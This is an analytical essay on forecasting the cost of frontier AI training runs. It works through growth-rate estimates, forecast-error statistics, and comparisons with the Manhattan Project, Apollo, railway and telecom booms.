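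Epoch AI suggested a related reason for the slower growth after about 2018. Early deep learning experiments were small relative to the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly. Runs above roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI said it was not confident in this explanation.

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of years. A forecast of the most expensive run should be based on the largest models, but the 2023 study's trend line for all systems ended at only $80,000 in mid-2022. The line for large-scale systems ended at $1 million, closer to the budgets of interest, but it came from 25 systems, and the 90% interval for its growth rate was 0.1 to 0.4 OOM a year, or 1.3x to 2.5x. The later estimate of 2.4x by Cottier and colleagues is just inside that range.

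The two trends also could not both continue. With spending growing at 0.51 OOM a year for the average system and 0.2 for the average large-scale system, the first would have overtaken the second around the start of 2026, which is impossible when "large-scale" means well above average. Epoch AI recognised the problem in 2023 and attributed much of the slow growth to the early AlphaGo outliers, but still took the result as evidence that spending on the largest systems had been growing more slowly.

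Estimates of growth in the largest models depend on how "largest" is defined. In 2024 Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 threshold with a simpler rule, under which a model counts if it was among the ten largest when it came out. On the same data for 2010 to 2024, computation grew 3.7x a year under the old rule and 5.3x under the new one. Computation for language models as a group grew even faster, at 9.5x a year from mid-2017, because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Once they had caught up, around 2020, growth for the largest language models fell to about 5x a year.

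### Why records stand still

Listing the records is the simplest way to follow the largest training run, but Sevilla and colleagues advised against fitting trends to them because outliers tend to dominate. Another problem is that a record stays the same until someone beats it.

Epoch AI's current list shows how long the record for training compute can go without a large increase. GNMT set a record of 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016. An image classifier raised it to 8.7 × 10²¹ in May 2018, and that record lasted until September 2019, so the record rose by only about a third in three years. Then Nvidia, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all beat it within nine months, and GPT-3 reached 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, a 36-fold increase. GPT-3's record lasted more than 14 months, until AI21 Labs passed it by about 20% in August 2021. Three weeks later, a Google model used five times as much compute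 as AI21 Labs had.

Long gaps like these can occur even when underlying growth is steady. If developers' budgets grow 2.4x a year but each record is ten times the last, a new record comes every 2.6 years. About 60% of one-year periods and about a quarter of two-year periods would then contain no new record, and a forecaster measuring one of them would find zero growth.

Lyzhov described such a plateau in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021). He counted less than one doubling in the size of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run with about a hundred times as much computation as GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lyzhov was right that the largest run had stopped doubling every few months, but the three flat years predicted later growth poorly. Some XPT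 teams based forecasts on a similar plateau in 2022.

The plateau also appears in dollar costs. In the 2023 study, AlphaGo Zero's $1.5 million cost remained the record for about four years. In Epoch AI's newer estimates, the record rose only from $4 million to $5 million between 2019 and 2022, or about 8% a year, before GPT-4 raised it eightfold.

At the time, nobody could be sure that the plateau was only a gap between records. Sevilla and colleagues listed several possible causes of slower growth, including the chip shortage that began in 2020, the difficulty of splitting one model across many machines, limits on budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. The shortage would end and engineers would learn to split models better, but the budget limits might last. The series of records would look the same whatever the cause until the next large model appeared.

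### Projecting $100 million to 2030

The table below starts with a training run that costs $100 million in 2023 and compounds that cost for seven years at each of four growth rates. The starting cost is a round number somewhat above GPT-4's estimated rental cost.

| Growth rate | Basis | Multiple after seven years | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% a year | Close to the plateau of 2019–2022 | 1.8 | $0.18 billion |
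| 0.2 OOM a year (1.6x) | Large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 25 | $2.5 billion |
| 2.4x a year | Frontier models since 2016 | 459 | $46 billion |
| 3.5x a year | Epoch AI's dashboard, 2026 | 6,434 | $640 billion |

These numbers show how sensitive a projection is to the growth rate. The highest result is about 3,600 times the lowest, although every rate has some basis in the same history. The results are not forecasts, because the calculation holds growth constant and does not account for whether anyone could pay.

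Using GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million as the starting point would lower every result by 60%, which is a small change compared with the effect of the growth rate. The horizon matters much more than the starting point. After two years the highest and lowest projections differ by a factor of ten, so a forecaster who uses an inaccurate growth rate can still be roughly right about the near future.

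### Long and short periods

The main reason to measure growth over a long period is that it contains more data, so one unusual model or one gap between records affects the result less. In Epoch AI's record costs from 2016 to 2025, annual growth ranged from 1.08x (2019 to 2022) to 4.6x (2022 to 2025) over three-year periods, but only from 1.7x to 2.2x over six-year periods. Part of this stability is automatic, because the six-year periods share most of their years.

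Short periods can also give much wider confidence intervals. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Starting from February 2022, the estimate was almost the same, at 4.4x, but the interval was 1.5x to 11.8x, which is too wide to rule out much. A period of intermediate length can be enough if the sample is good. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives an interval of 4x to 6x.

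A better test of a growth rate is whether it would have predicted the training compute of later models. Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 to see whether older data would have roughly predicted GPT-4's training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows the same projection for two rates Epoch AI calculated from data up to June 2020, along with OpenAI's rate and Lyzhov's plateau.

| Growth rate | Period | Projection for March 2023 | Error |
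|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5x (OpenAI) | 2012–2017 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 times too high |
| 6.9x (frontier models) | 2010–2020 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 times too high |
| 3.2x (notable models) | 2010–2020 | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 times too low |
| At most 1.26x (largest runs) | 2018–2021 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 35 times too low |

Growth rates measured over the two ten-year periods gave far better projections than those measured over the shorter periods. Their accuracy was partly due to the starting point, because GPT-3 had just set a record. Starting from the record that stood a month earlier would have made the projection in every row a little over a third as large.

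A long period is only useful if growth had similar causes throughout. From 1952 to 2010, training computation doubled every 21 months. A forecaster who relied on that rate in October 2015, when the first AlphaGo held the record, would have predicted a sixfold increase by May 2020. The actual increase on Epoch AI's current list was about 800-fold.

The argument for measuring over a short period is that the causes of recent growth are the ones that will be at work in the near future. Developers in 2026 are large companies with paying customers, unlike the academic groups of 2012 or even OpenAI in 2020. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) traces the present boom to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in the following year, and data from before the launch could not have reflected that boom.

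Someone forecasting from the end of 2022 would have done badly with either period. Extending the record cost's growth since 2016, 1.7x a year, gives $25 million for 2025. Extending the last three years gives $6 million. The actual record was about $500 million, so the longer period was better but still twenty times too low. (Both calculations use cost estimates that researchers made later, which a forecaster in 2022 would not have had.)

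The causes of recent growth can also fade quickly. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. A forecaster who measured only the first year of the boom would have greatly overestimated later growth. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is still growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x, which is indirect evidence that the companies behind the recent growth are still expanding.

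One compromise is to start the period at the last clear change in the trend. Epoch AI compared a constant growth rate for frontier computation with a rate that changes once, using a test that penalises complexity. The changing rate scored better in all 1,000 resamplings of the data. The best estimate for the date of the change was January 2018, but the plausible range was October 2016 to August 2019. The method required at least ten models on each side of the change, so it cannot identify a change until ten frontier models have followed it.

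There is a strong case for measuring growth in training costs from around 2016 or later, because companies became the main funders then. The case for starting after ChatGPT is weaker. Growth in that period has the relevant causes, but the record cost has jumped only a few times since then, and leaving out Grok 4 would cut the growth rate for 2022 to 2025 from 4.6x to about 2.2x a year.

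## From a past growth rate to the probability of a large increase

At 2.4x a year, training spending takes about 2.6 years to rise tenfold. At 8.6% a year, close to the pace of the 2019–2022 plateau, it takes about 28 years. A tenfold rise within five years would therefore be certain if growth stayed at the first rate and impossible if it stayed at the second. Estimating the probability of such a rise from either rate also requires an estimate of how far growth could depart from its past average.

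### How much a count of past windows is worth

The share of past five-year windows with a large increase gives a probability directly, but the windows overlap. A decade of annual growth data contains six such windows, and at most two of them share no years. If growth in each year is independent of the others, the growth totals of windows that start a year apart have a correlation of 0.8.

One exceptional year can therefore determine the result for several windows at once. GPT-4 raised the record training cost eightfold in 2023. If the record had not risen that year, and growth in the other years had been the same, it would have risen tenfold in two out of five windows between 2016 and 2025 instead of four out of five.

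If the true chance of a tenfold rise is one half, and growth is independent from year to year and normally distributed, six overlapping windows give about as much information about that chance as 2.1 independent ones. Two independent windows can't establish much, because an event with a probability of 22% would still happen in both about one time in twenty.

Banks face the same difficulty when they estimate possible losses from overlapping periods. According to *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026), 250 overlapping ten-day totals provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. In the paper's numerical tests, overlapping samples also produced risk estimates that were too low. A forecaster who judged the uncertainty of training costs from the spread of overlapping windows could likewise underestimate it.

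Working with yearly changes is more efficient. The years from 2016 to 2025 contain nine of them, but this approach requires an assumption about how yearly changes combine.

### Uncertainty about the trend and about the future

Published growth rates usually come with an interval, such as 2.0x to 2.9x around an estimate of 2.4x. The interval covers uncertainty about the average growth rate in the past. It is too narrow for a forecast because actual growth will also differ from that average.

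The 2023 study by Epoch AI drew 1,000 random samples from its 124 systems, with repeats allowed, and fitted a line to each. The middle 90% of the slopes ran from 0.45 to 0.57 OOM a year. Extending the lines to 2030 gave an average cost of $500 million, with an interval from $90 million to $3 billion. This interval is for the trend line, and a single system's cost can fall far from that line, as AlphaGo Zero's did. With enough data, the interval for the slope would shrink almost to nothing, but the cost of the next large model would still be hard to predict.

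The probability of a large increase also depends on whether departures from the trend last. An ordinary regression line treats them as temporary, so an unusually expensive year affects the forecast for later years only by slightly shifting the fitted line. In a random walk with drift, each year's growth starts from the previous year's spending, so surprises accumulate. The random walk seems closer to how companies budget, since a developer that has just built a very large cluster will probably use it again. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, because its record stood for years.

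### The error of a trend forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the forecast error of a random walk with drift and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies. Let *y* be the base-10 logarithm of cost. Each year it changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock *n*, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

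The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The changes in between cancel, so the estimate depends only on the first and last values:

estimated μ = (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋ₘ) ÷ *m*

Record training costs rose from $200,000 for GNMT in 2016 to $500 million for Grok 4, or 2.4x a year. If GNMT really cost $400,000, growth was 2.2x a year.

The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the estimated drift. Its error has two parts:

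error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The average of *m* independent changes has a variance of σ²/*m*. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², so the first part contributes σ²τ²/*m*. The second part is a sum of τ independent shocks and contributes σ²τ. The two parts depend on shocks from different years, so their variances add:

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

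The table below uses eight years of past data and assumes that σ is 0.3 OOM.

| Years ahead | τ (future shocks) | τ²/*m* (error in the drift) | Standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 OOM | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.73 OOM | 5.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.85 OOM | 7.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.2 OOM | 16 |

Future shocks account for most of the forecast's uncertainty at first. Error in the estimated drift contributes equally once the forecast period is as long as the period covered by the data, and contributes more beyond that. For an eight-year forecast from eight years of data, one standard deviation is a factor of 16 in either direction.

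At 2.4x a year, the central forecast is that spending will rise by 1.9 orders of magnitude (OOM) in five years. A tenfold rise is 1 OOM, which is 1.05 standard deviations below that forecast, so the formula gives about an 85% chance that spending will be at least ten times as high.

| Past growth rate | Time to rise tenfold on trend | Chance of a tenfold rise after five years | Chance of a hundredfold rise |
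|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% a year | 28 years | 17% | 2% |
| 0.2 OOM a year (1.6x) | 5 years | 50% | 12% |
| 2.4x a year | 2.6 years | 85% | 45% |
| 3.5x a year | 1.8 years | 98% | 80% |

### How large the shocks are

The choice of σ matters about as much as the choice of growth rate. In the first row, nearly all of the 17% comes from assuming that a slow-growing series has shocks as large as a fast-growing one. But Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger shocks. A straight line through their data implies a σ of 0.30 OOM for a series that changes by 2.4x a year. DNA sequencing, the fastest in their sample, fell in cost by about 2.3x a year with a σ of 0.36 OOM. These data cover technology costs, not budgets, but they make 0.3 a reasonable assumption.

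The nine yearly changes in the record training cost have a higher standard deviation, 0.43 OOM, because the record stays flat in some years and jumps in others. With that value and nine years of data, and allowing for σ itself being an estimate, the chance that the record will rise at least tenfold from 2025 to 2030 is about 76%. This is close to the four in five from counting windows.

The formula also gives a 90% interval for 2030, from about $240 million to $6.3 trillion, around a central forecast of $39 billion. Both ends show the model's limits. The low end is impossible, since a record cannot fall below the $500 million already reached, and the formula does not account for whether anyone could raise enough money to reach the high end.

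Estimating σ from a few years of data widens the interval because the estimate may be too low. If the shocks are normal, the error measured in estimated standard deviations follows Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With *m* = 8, a 90% interval extends 1.89 estimated standard deviations each way instead of 1.64.

The formula also needs correcting if shocks in neighbouring years are related. In Farmer and Lafond's data, one year of unusually fast improvement tended to follow another, which made the squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula predicted. Applying their correction to the example above raises the standard deviation from 0.73 to about 0.94 OOM at four years and from 1.2 to about 1.6 OOM at eight. Record training costs appear to show the opposite pattern, with a quiet year usually following a jump. The simple formula would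 then overstate the uncertainty at long horizons, but nine changes are too few to be sure.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. At each date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/*m* predicts. Pooling many technologies was essential because the errors of such forecasts for a single technology are not independent, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes. A test on training costs alone would soon rely on overlapping windows.

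### A projection to 2040

In the same 2023 study, Epoch AI forecast when the cost of the most expensive training run would pass $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. The study's highest cost estimate was $3.27 million, for Google's Minerva in mid-2022. If costs grew from there by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, they would reach $233 billion in 2032. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, they would reach it in 2047.

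For its preferred forecast, Epoch AI averaged the growth rates for all systems and for large-scale systems, which gave 0.39 OOM a year. It then halved this to 0.2 (90% interval 0.1 to 0.3), partly in deference to Cotra's argument that growth would slow after 2025, and said it chose the size of the cut by intuition. The forecast started from $380 million in 2025 (90% interval $55 million to $1.5 billion).

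An increase from $380 million to $233 billion is 2.79 orders of magnitude (OOM). At 0.2 OOM a year, it would take 13.9 years, until late 2038. Epoch AI's simulation gave 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062.

The interval covers uncertainty about the starting cost and the average growth rate. Epoch AI calculated each end by fixing growth at one of its bounds and taking the outer bound of the resulting dates. The year 2062 combines slow growth with a low starting cost, and 2033 combines fast growth with a high one. These extremes are unlikely to occur together, so the interval is probably wider than a 90% interval should be under the model's assumptions, as Epoch AI acknowledged. Epoch AI used this shortcut because simulating the whole range of growth rates gave nonsensical results, such as waits of 100 years. A growth rate close to zero can make the wait almost unlimited.

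Epoch AI's interval includes uncertainty about the growth rate and the starting cost but leaves out yearly shocks. With a σ of 0.3 OOM, the shocks would add a standard deviation of 1.16 OOM over 15 years, compared with about 0.91 OOM from the growth rate and 0.44 OOM from the starting cost. Including the shocks would make the spread of possible costs in 2040 about 50% wider.

The projection also uses one growth rate throughout, but Epoch AI did not expect growth to be that steady. It thought growth would probably exceed 0.3 orders of magnitude a year over some two- to five-year period, once AI demonstrably had a major effect on the economy. Growth that fast early on could bring the crossing date forward by years, even if growth later slowed.

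### Why fast growth tends to slow down

People ask how long training costs can keep rising because of how fast they have already risen, and this creates a selection bias. Past growth reflects both a lasting tendency and chance, and chance has usually boosted the series that stand out for fast growth. Their growth is therefore likely to slow even if the underlying process doesn't change. The forecast-error formula doesn't account for this because it treats the estimated drift as equally likely to be too high or too low.

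Farmer and Lafond's own test has a mild form of the problem. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which ones to drop. Even in this favourable sample, when forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

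National economies provide a larger record of how long fast growth lasts. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compared growth in GDP per person across decades in up to 142 countries. A country that grew one percentage point faster than another in one decade grew, on average, only about 0.3 points faster in the next. The paper also lists 28 episodes of growth above 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, but the method could not detect episodes shorter than eight, so the true median may be lower. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, 19 were followed by slower growth and two, in South Korea and China, by faster growth. Median growth afterwards was 2.1% a year, about the world average.

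Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, similarly found no persistence in companies' long-term earnings growth beyond chance.

A forecaster can correct for this by moving the past growth rate towards the average of a reference class. Suppose the class is Epoch AI's seven fast-growing US companies, with median revenue growth of 1.3x a year (0.11 OOM), and suppose that 0.3 of the difference persists, as it did for countries. The corrected rate for training costs is then

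0.11 + 0.3 × (0.38 − 0.11) = 0.19 OOM a year

or about 1.6x. The chance of a tenfold rise in five years falls from 85% to about one half. Both inputs come from series that may have little in common with training budgets, so the result mainly shows how much the correction can matter. It is also close to the 0.2 OOM that Epoch AI reached by intuition.

Growth rates tend to regress to the mean, but AI companies' revenue growth has recently accelerated. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion in August 2026. Growth rose from 3.1x a year to 4.7x and then 7.5x. A forecast made at the start of 2025 with the usual correction for regression to the mean would have been far too low. Pritchett and Summers also found that fast growth persisted more than slow growth, with coefficients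 of 0.44 for countries above the average and 0.07 for those below it.

### Sudden changes and the case for extrapolation

The random walk allows growth to vary from year to year around a fixed drift, but real growth rates sometimes shift abruptly and stay at the new level. Brazil's GDP per person grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. Pritchett and Summers suspected that standard methods, applied in 1980, would have given this slowdown an extremely low probability.

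A simple way to include such a change is to give it a yearly probability. Suppose training costs grow 2.4x a year, but each year there is a 10% chance that growth drops permanently to 8.6%. The chance of no drop in five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Averaged over the possible dates of the drop, with the same shocks as before, the chance of a tenfold rise falls from 85% to about 67%. The 10% is an assumption, and it is hard to estimate from history because each series contains so few changes. Growth can also speed up, as it did when companies took over the funding of large training runs.

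A test for a past break in a growth trend doesn't give the probability of another break. Epoch AI ran such a test on frontier computation and repeated it for revenue in *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025).

Farmer and Lafond have a good reply to these doubts. They left several clear breaks in trend in their data, and the forecasts were still useful. They argued that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. Forecast errors also shrank as they used more past data, up to 16 years, the longest window they examined in detail. If drifts had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Alternatives such as expert judgment have also failed. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by about a factor of three.

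This defence is stronger for the price of a technology than for the amount people spend on it. Farmer and Lafond observed that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth, and training spending resembles production in this respect. They noted that a forecast for nuclear power based only on past growth would have been far more optimistic in 1980 than in 2015. Extrapolating recent growth is still a sensible starting point for forecasting training budgets a few years ahead. Over ten years or more, the case for assuming slower growth is much stronger, and the range around any forecast should span several orders of magnitude.

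## Which past projects to compare with

No training run up to 2025 is known to have cost as much as $1 billion, so past runs can't show how much a company or a government might eventually be willing to pay. Forecasters therefore look for evidence in other fields. Cotra used the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Some XPT teams also looked to past megaprojects.

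Cotra, as quoted by Hadshar, put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of a year's GDP spread over five years, or 0.34% a year, and that of Apollo at about 3.6% over its four peak years, or 0.9% a year. Using these as anchors, she assumed that spending on a single training run could reach at most about 1% of the largest country's GDP. Budget records roughly support her Manhattan Project figure, but her Apollo figure is about twice what they show.

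### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The US Congress's research service compared the two programmes in Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), which puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. US GDP grew by more than half in those years and averaged $196 billion, according to the government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*. The project's total cost was therefore 1.1% of an average year's GDP. Cotra's 1.7% implies a GDP of about $129 billion, which is roughly what it was when the project began.

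The NASA history *Chariots for Apollo* lists Apollo's funding by fiscal year. The total was $10.7 billion from 1964 to 1967, the four years when Apollo's share of GDP was highest. GDP averaged $725 billion a year over that period, so Apollo's funding averaged 0.37% of GDP a year, or about 1.5% of one year's GDP in total. The $10.7 billion excludes facilities and salaries, which The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts at $5.2 billion, on top of $20.6 billion in direct costs. Adding a proportional share of them raises the four-year total to about 1.9% of one year's GDP.

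NASA's entire budget peaked at about 0.8% of GDP, as Berg and Ho (2025) note in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, so Apollo alone could not have averaged 0.9%. Apollo cost $25.8 billion in total from 1960 to 1973, which is 3.6% of average annual GDP in the four peak years. Cotra's figure may come from dividing the cost of all fourteen years, rather than four, by a single year's GDP.

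| Measure | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Total as a share of an average year's GDP | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Average share per year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Share in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Cotra's figure, per year | 0.34% | 0.9% |

Apollo's total share was nearly three times the Manhattan Project's because Apollo lasted nearly three times as long. The peak-year shares come from Stine, who dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1944 and puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.9 billion. That leaves only about $0.3 billion for later years, so 1944 is more plausible.

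Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP is about 2.5 times what either project cost in its peak year. This difference is modest for a forecast, since spending that grows 2.4x a year rises by that much in about a year. Converting old costs into current dollars can introduce an error of similar size. Dreier's cost data, in *Project Apollo 1960*, put Apollo at $298 billion adjusted for inflation, but at $655 billion when scaled to the same share of the 2020 economy as it took up in the 1960s.

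Apollo's budget also shows how abruptly growth can stop. It rose from $160 million in fiscal 1962 to $2.2 billion in 1964, or 3.7x a year. Extending that rate for two more years would have given a prediction of $31 billion for 1966. The actual budget was $3.0 billion, and by 1969, the year of the first landing, it had fallen to $2.0 billion. Stine found the same rapid rise and decline in the Manhattan Project and in federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s.

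Comparing either project with a training run also means comparing a whole programme with only one part of an AI project. More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, according to Brookings. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4%. AI developers likewise need expensive computing clusters, and a training run uses a cluster for only a few months. Cotra estimated that an entire AI project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. On that estimate, a project with 0.4% of GDP to spend, about $122 billion in 2025, could afford a final run of $12 billion to $61 billion.

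### Railways, telecoms and AI data centres

Private investors have paid for undertakings much larger than Apollo. In the table below, the shares for American railroads and telecoms come from *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a post on an investor's blog. The AI figures are the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet as a share of US GDP, with the spending data taken from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026).

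| Boom | Share of GDP | Speed of the rise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Nearly 7% in 1847 | Several-fold in three years | Railway shares lost more than half their 1845 value by 1850 |
| American railroads | 6.0% in 1870 | Track length doubled between 1865 and 1873 | Financial panic in 1873 and many bankruptcies |
| US telecoms | 1.2% in 2000 | Investment roughly doubled in four years | Investment fell by about half in three years |
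| AI data centres | 1.3% in 2025, about 2.5% projected for 2026 | Fourfold from 2020 to 2025, then twofold in a year | Not yet known |

The AI shares are rough. The five companies also build outside the United States and spend some of their money on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. On the other hand, the figures omit every other company that builds data centres.

Lists of project spending as a share of GDP often mix different measures. The same blog post gives 0.9% for the Manhattan Project in 1945 and 0.7% for Apollo in 1966. The Manhattan figure is about $2.0 billion, close to the project's entire cost. The Apollo figure is $5.3 billion, far more than Apollo's budget that year and closer to NASA's total budget.

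A similar problem affects comparisons of the size of the AI and railroad booms. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment in US data centres and their equipment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. He says this is larger, relative to the economy, than the major American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecoms. That seems to conflict with the 6.0% for railroads in 1870, probably because 6.0% is for a single peak year and Van Nieuwerburgh compares averages over whole booms. Companies also have yet to spend most of the money he projects for AI.

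The effect on GDP is much smaller than the investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the US economy without the data-centre boom. He found that, because companies import most of the equipment, the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. Furman still expects the buildout to be among the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history. His 0.3% is an effect on GDP rather than an amount invested, so comparing it with the 6.0% for railroads would misleadingly make the AI boom look a twentieth the size of the railroad boom.

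Part of the increase in spending also comes from higher prices. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices had risen in sectors that supply data centres directly, such as memory chips.

American railroad track grew about 9% a year before the crash of 1873, and telecom investment grew about 20% a year before 2000, both far slower than the 2.4x a year for training costs. But these industries were already large relative to the economy, which limited their growth. Two tenfold increases from 1% of GDP would equal the entire economy. The record training run of 2025, at about $500 million, cost less than 0.002% of US GDP. To match the Manhattan Project's peak year as a share of GDP, a run would have to cost about 240 times as much, which would take more than six years at 2.4x a year. National megaprojects are therefore little help in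 judging how fast training costs will grow over the next two or three years, but they become relevant in forecasts for the 2030s.

### How similar the cases are

The US government funded the Manhattan Project and Apollo without expecting a profit. The Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and it ended up costing fifteen times that. Stine reports that in February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about. Investors rarely give company managers such freedom. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their capital spending. So far the wider economic gains from AI are hard to see, and Carollo and colleagues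 think the recent pickup in US productivity probably has earlier causes.

In this respect, the railway and telecom booms are better comparisons than Apollo. They show that investors will put several per cent of GDP into a new technology before they know what it will earn, and that such investment can collapse within a few years even when the technology turns out to be useful.

Fear of a rival can increase a project's budget, though. According to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026), the United States spent about $290 billion in 2025 dollars on Apollo up to the first landing, while Artemis, its current programme to land people on the Moon, will have cost roughly $105 billion by the same point. The two programmes have much the same goal, but in the 1960s the Soviet Union was trying to get there first. Competition between AI developers might also increase spending,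 provided that investors are willing to fund it.

The two government projects also had a fixed goal. An unfinished Moon program is worth very little, so a government that has paid for half of one has a strong reason to pay for the rest, even after large overruns. That reason disappears once it reaches the goal. NASA's budget proposal in 1973 said that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no funding for the next year. An AI developer can stop after any run and still sell the model it has. Whether it pays for a larger run depends mostly on how well the last one turned out and how much investors think the next one could earn. Training budgets are therefore easier to cut than Apollo's was before the Moon landing, but they have no final goal that would automatically end the spending.

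Railway track can last for decades, and telecom companies were still using fibre from the 1990s long after the firms that laid it had failed. AI chips age much faster. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, a chip keeps about a fifth of its value after five years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that IT equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI training campus, with buildings and power making up the rest. A railway company could largely stop building once its network was complete, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying chips. High spending may therefore last longer than it did for railways, but if it collapses, the companies will be left with much less of lasting value.

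The largest difference is that the railway and telecom shares describe whole industries, while a forecast of training costs is about a single run. Between 2020 and 2025, the five companies' capital spending rose about fourfold, but the record training cost on Epoch AI's list rose 125-fold, from $4 million to $500 million. Most of that increase came from single runs taking up a larger share of the industry's spending.

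In 2025 the record run cost about 1/800 as much as the five companies' capital spending, compared with 1/24,000 in 2020. The run's cost is amortized and the capital spending is not, so the levels are hard to interpret, but the change over time is clear. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of investment averages $1.3 trillion a year. At that level, the record run would cost $1.6 billion if the ratio stays at 1/800 and nearly $50 billion if it rises thirtyfold again. Two forecasters who agree about the size of the AI boom could therefore differ thirtyfold about the cost of the largest run, which makes the industry's investment a poor reference class unless one also knows how much of it will go to that run.

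### What a national AI project could spend

A government could deliberately raise that share. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run such a programme could carry out if the US government pooled private companies' computing power and spent the same share of GDP as the earlier projects did at their peaks. They did not predict that this would happen.

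Berg and Ho used 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year, and 0.8% for Apollo, or about $244 billion. The 0.8% covers all of NASA, so a figure based on Apollo's own peak would be only about half as large. Spending $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware that improves by 30% a year, would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They assumed that the chips would reach 40% of their peak speed and use a number format that doubles that peak.

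As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales of AI hardware to American buyers. If the project could use all that hardware, it would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, and could reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they concluded that the government could supply it by giving the project priority for new gas-fired plants.

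The training run itself would use up only a small part of a project's money. A project that spends $244 billion a year for three years puts about $590 billion into hardware. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, 100 days of use takes about 9% off the hardware's value, so the amortized cost of the run would be roughly $40 billion to $50 billion, or 80 to 100 times the 2025 record. A forecaster who used the project's whole budget as the cost of the run would overstate that cost about fifteenfold.

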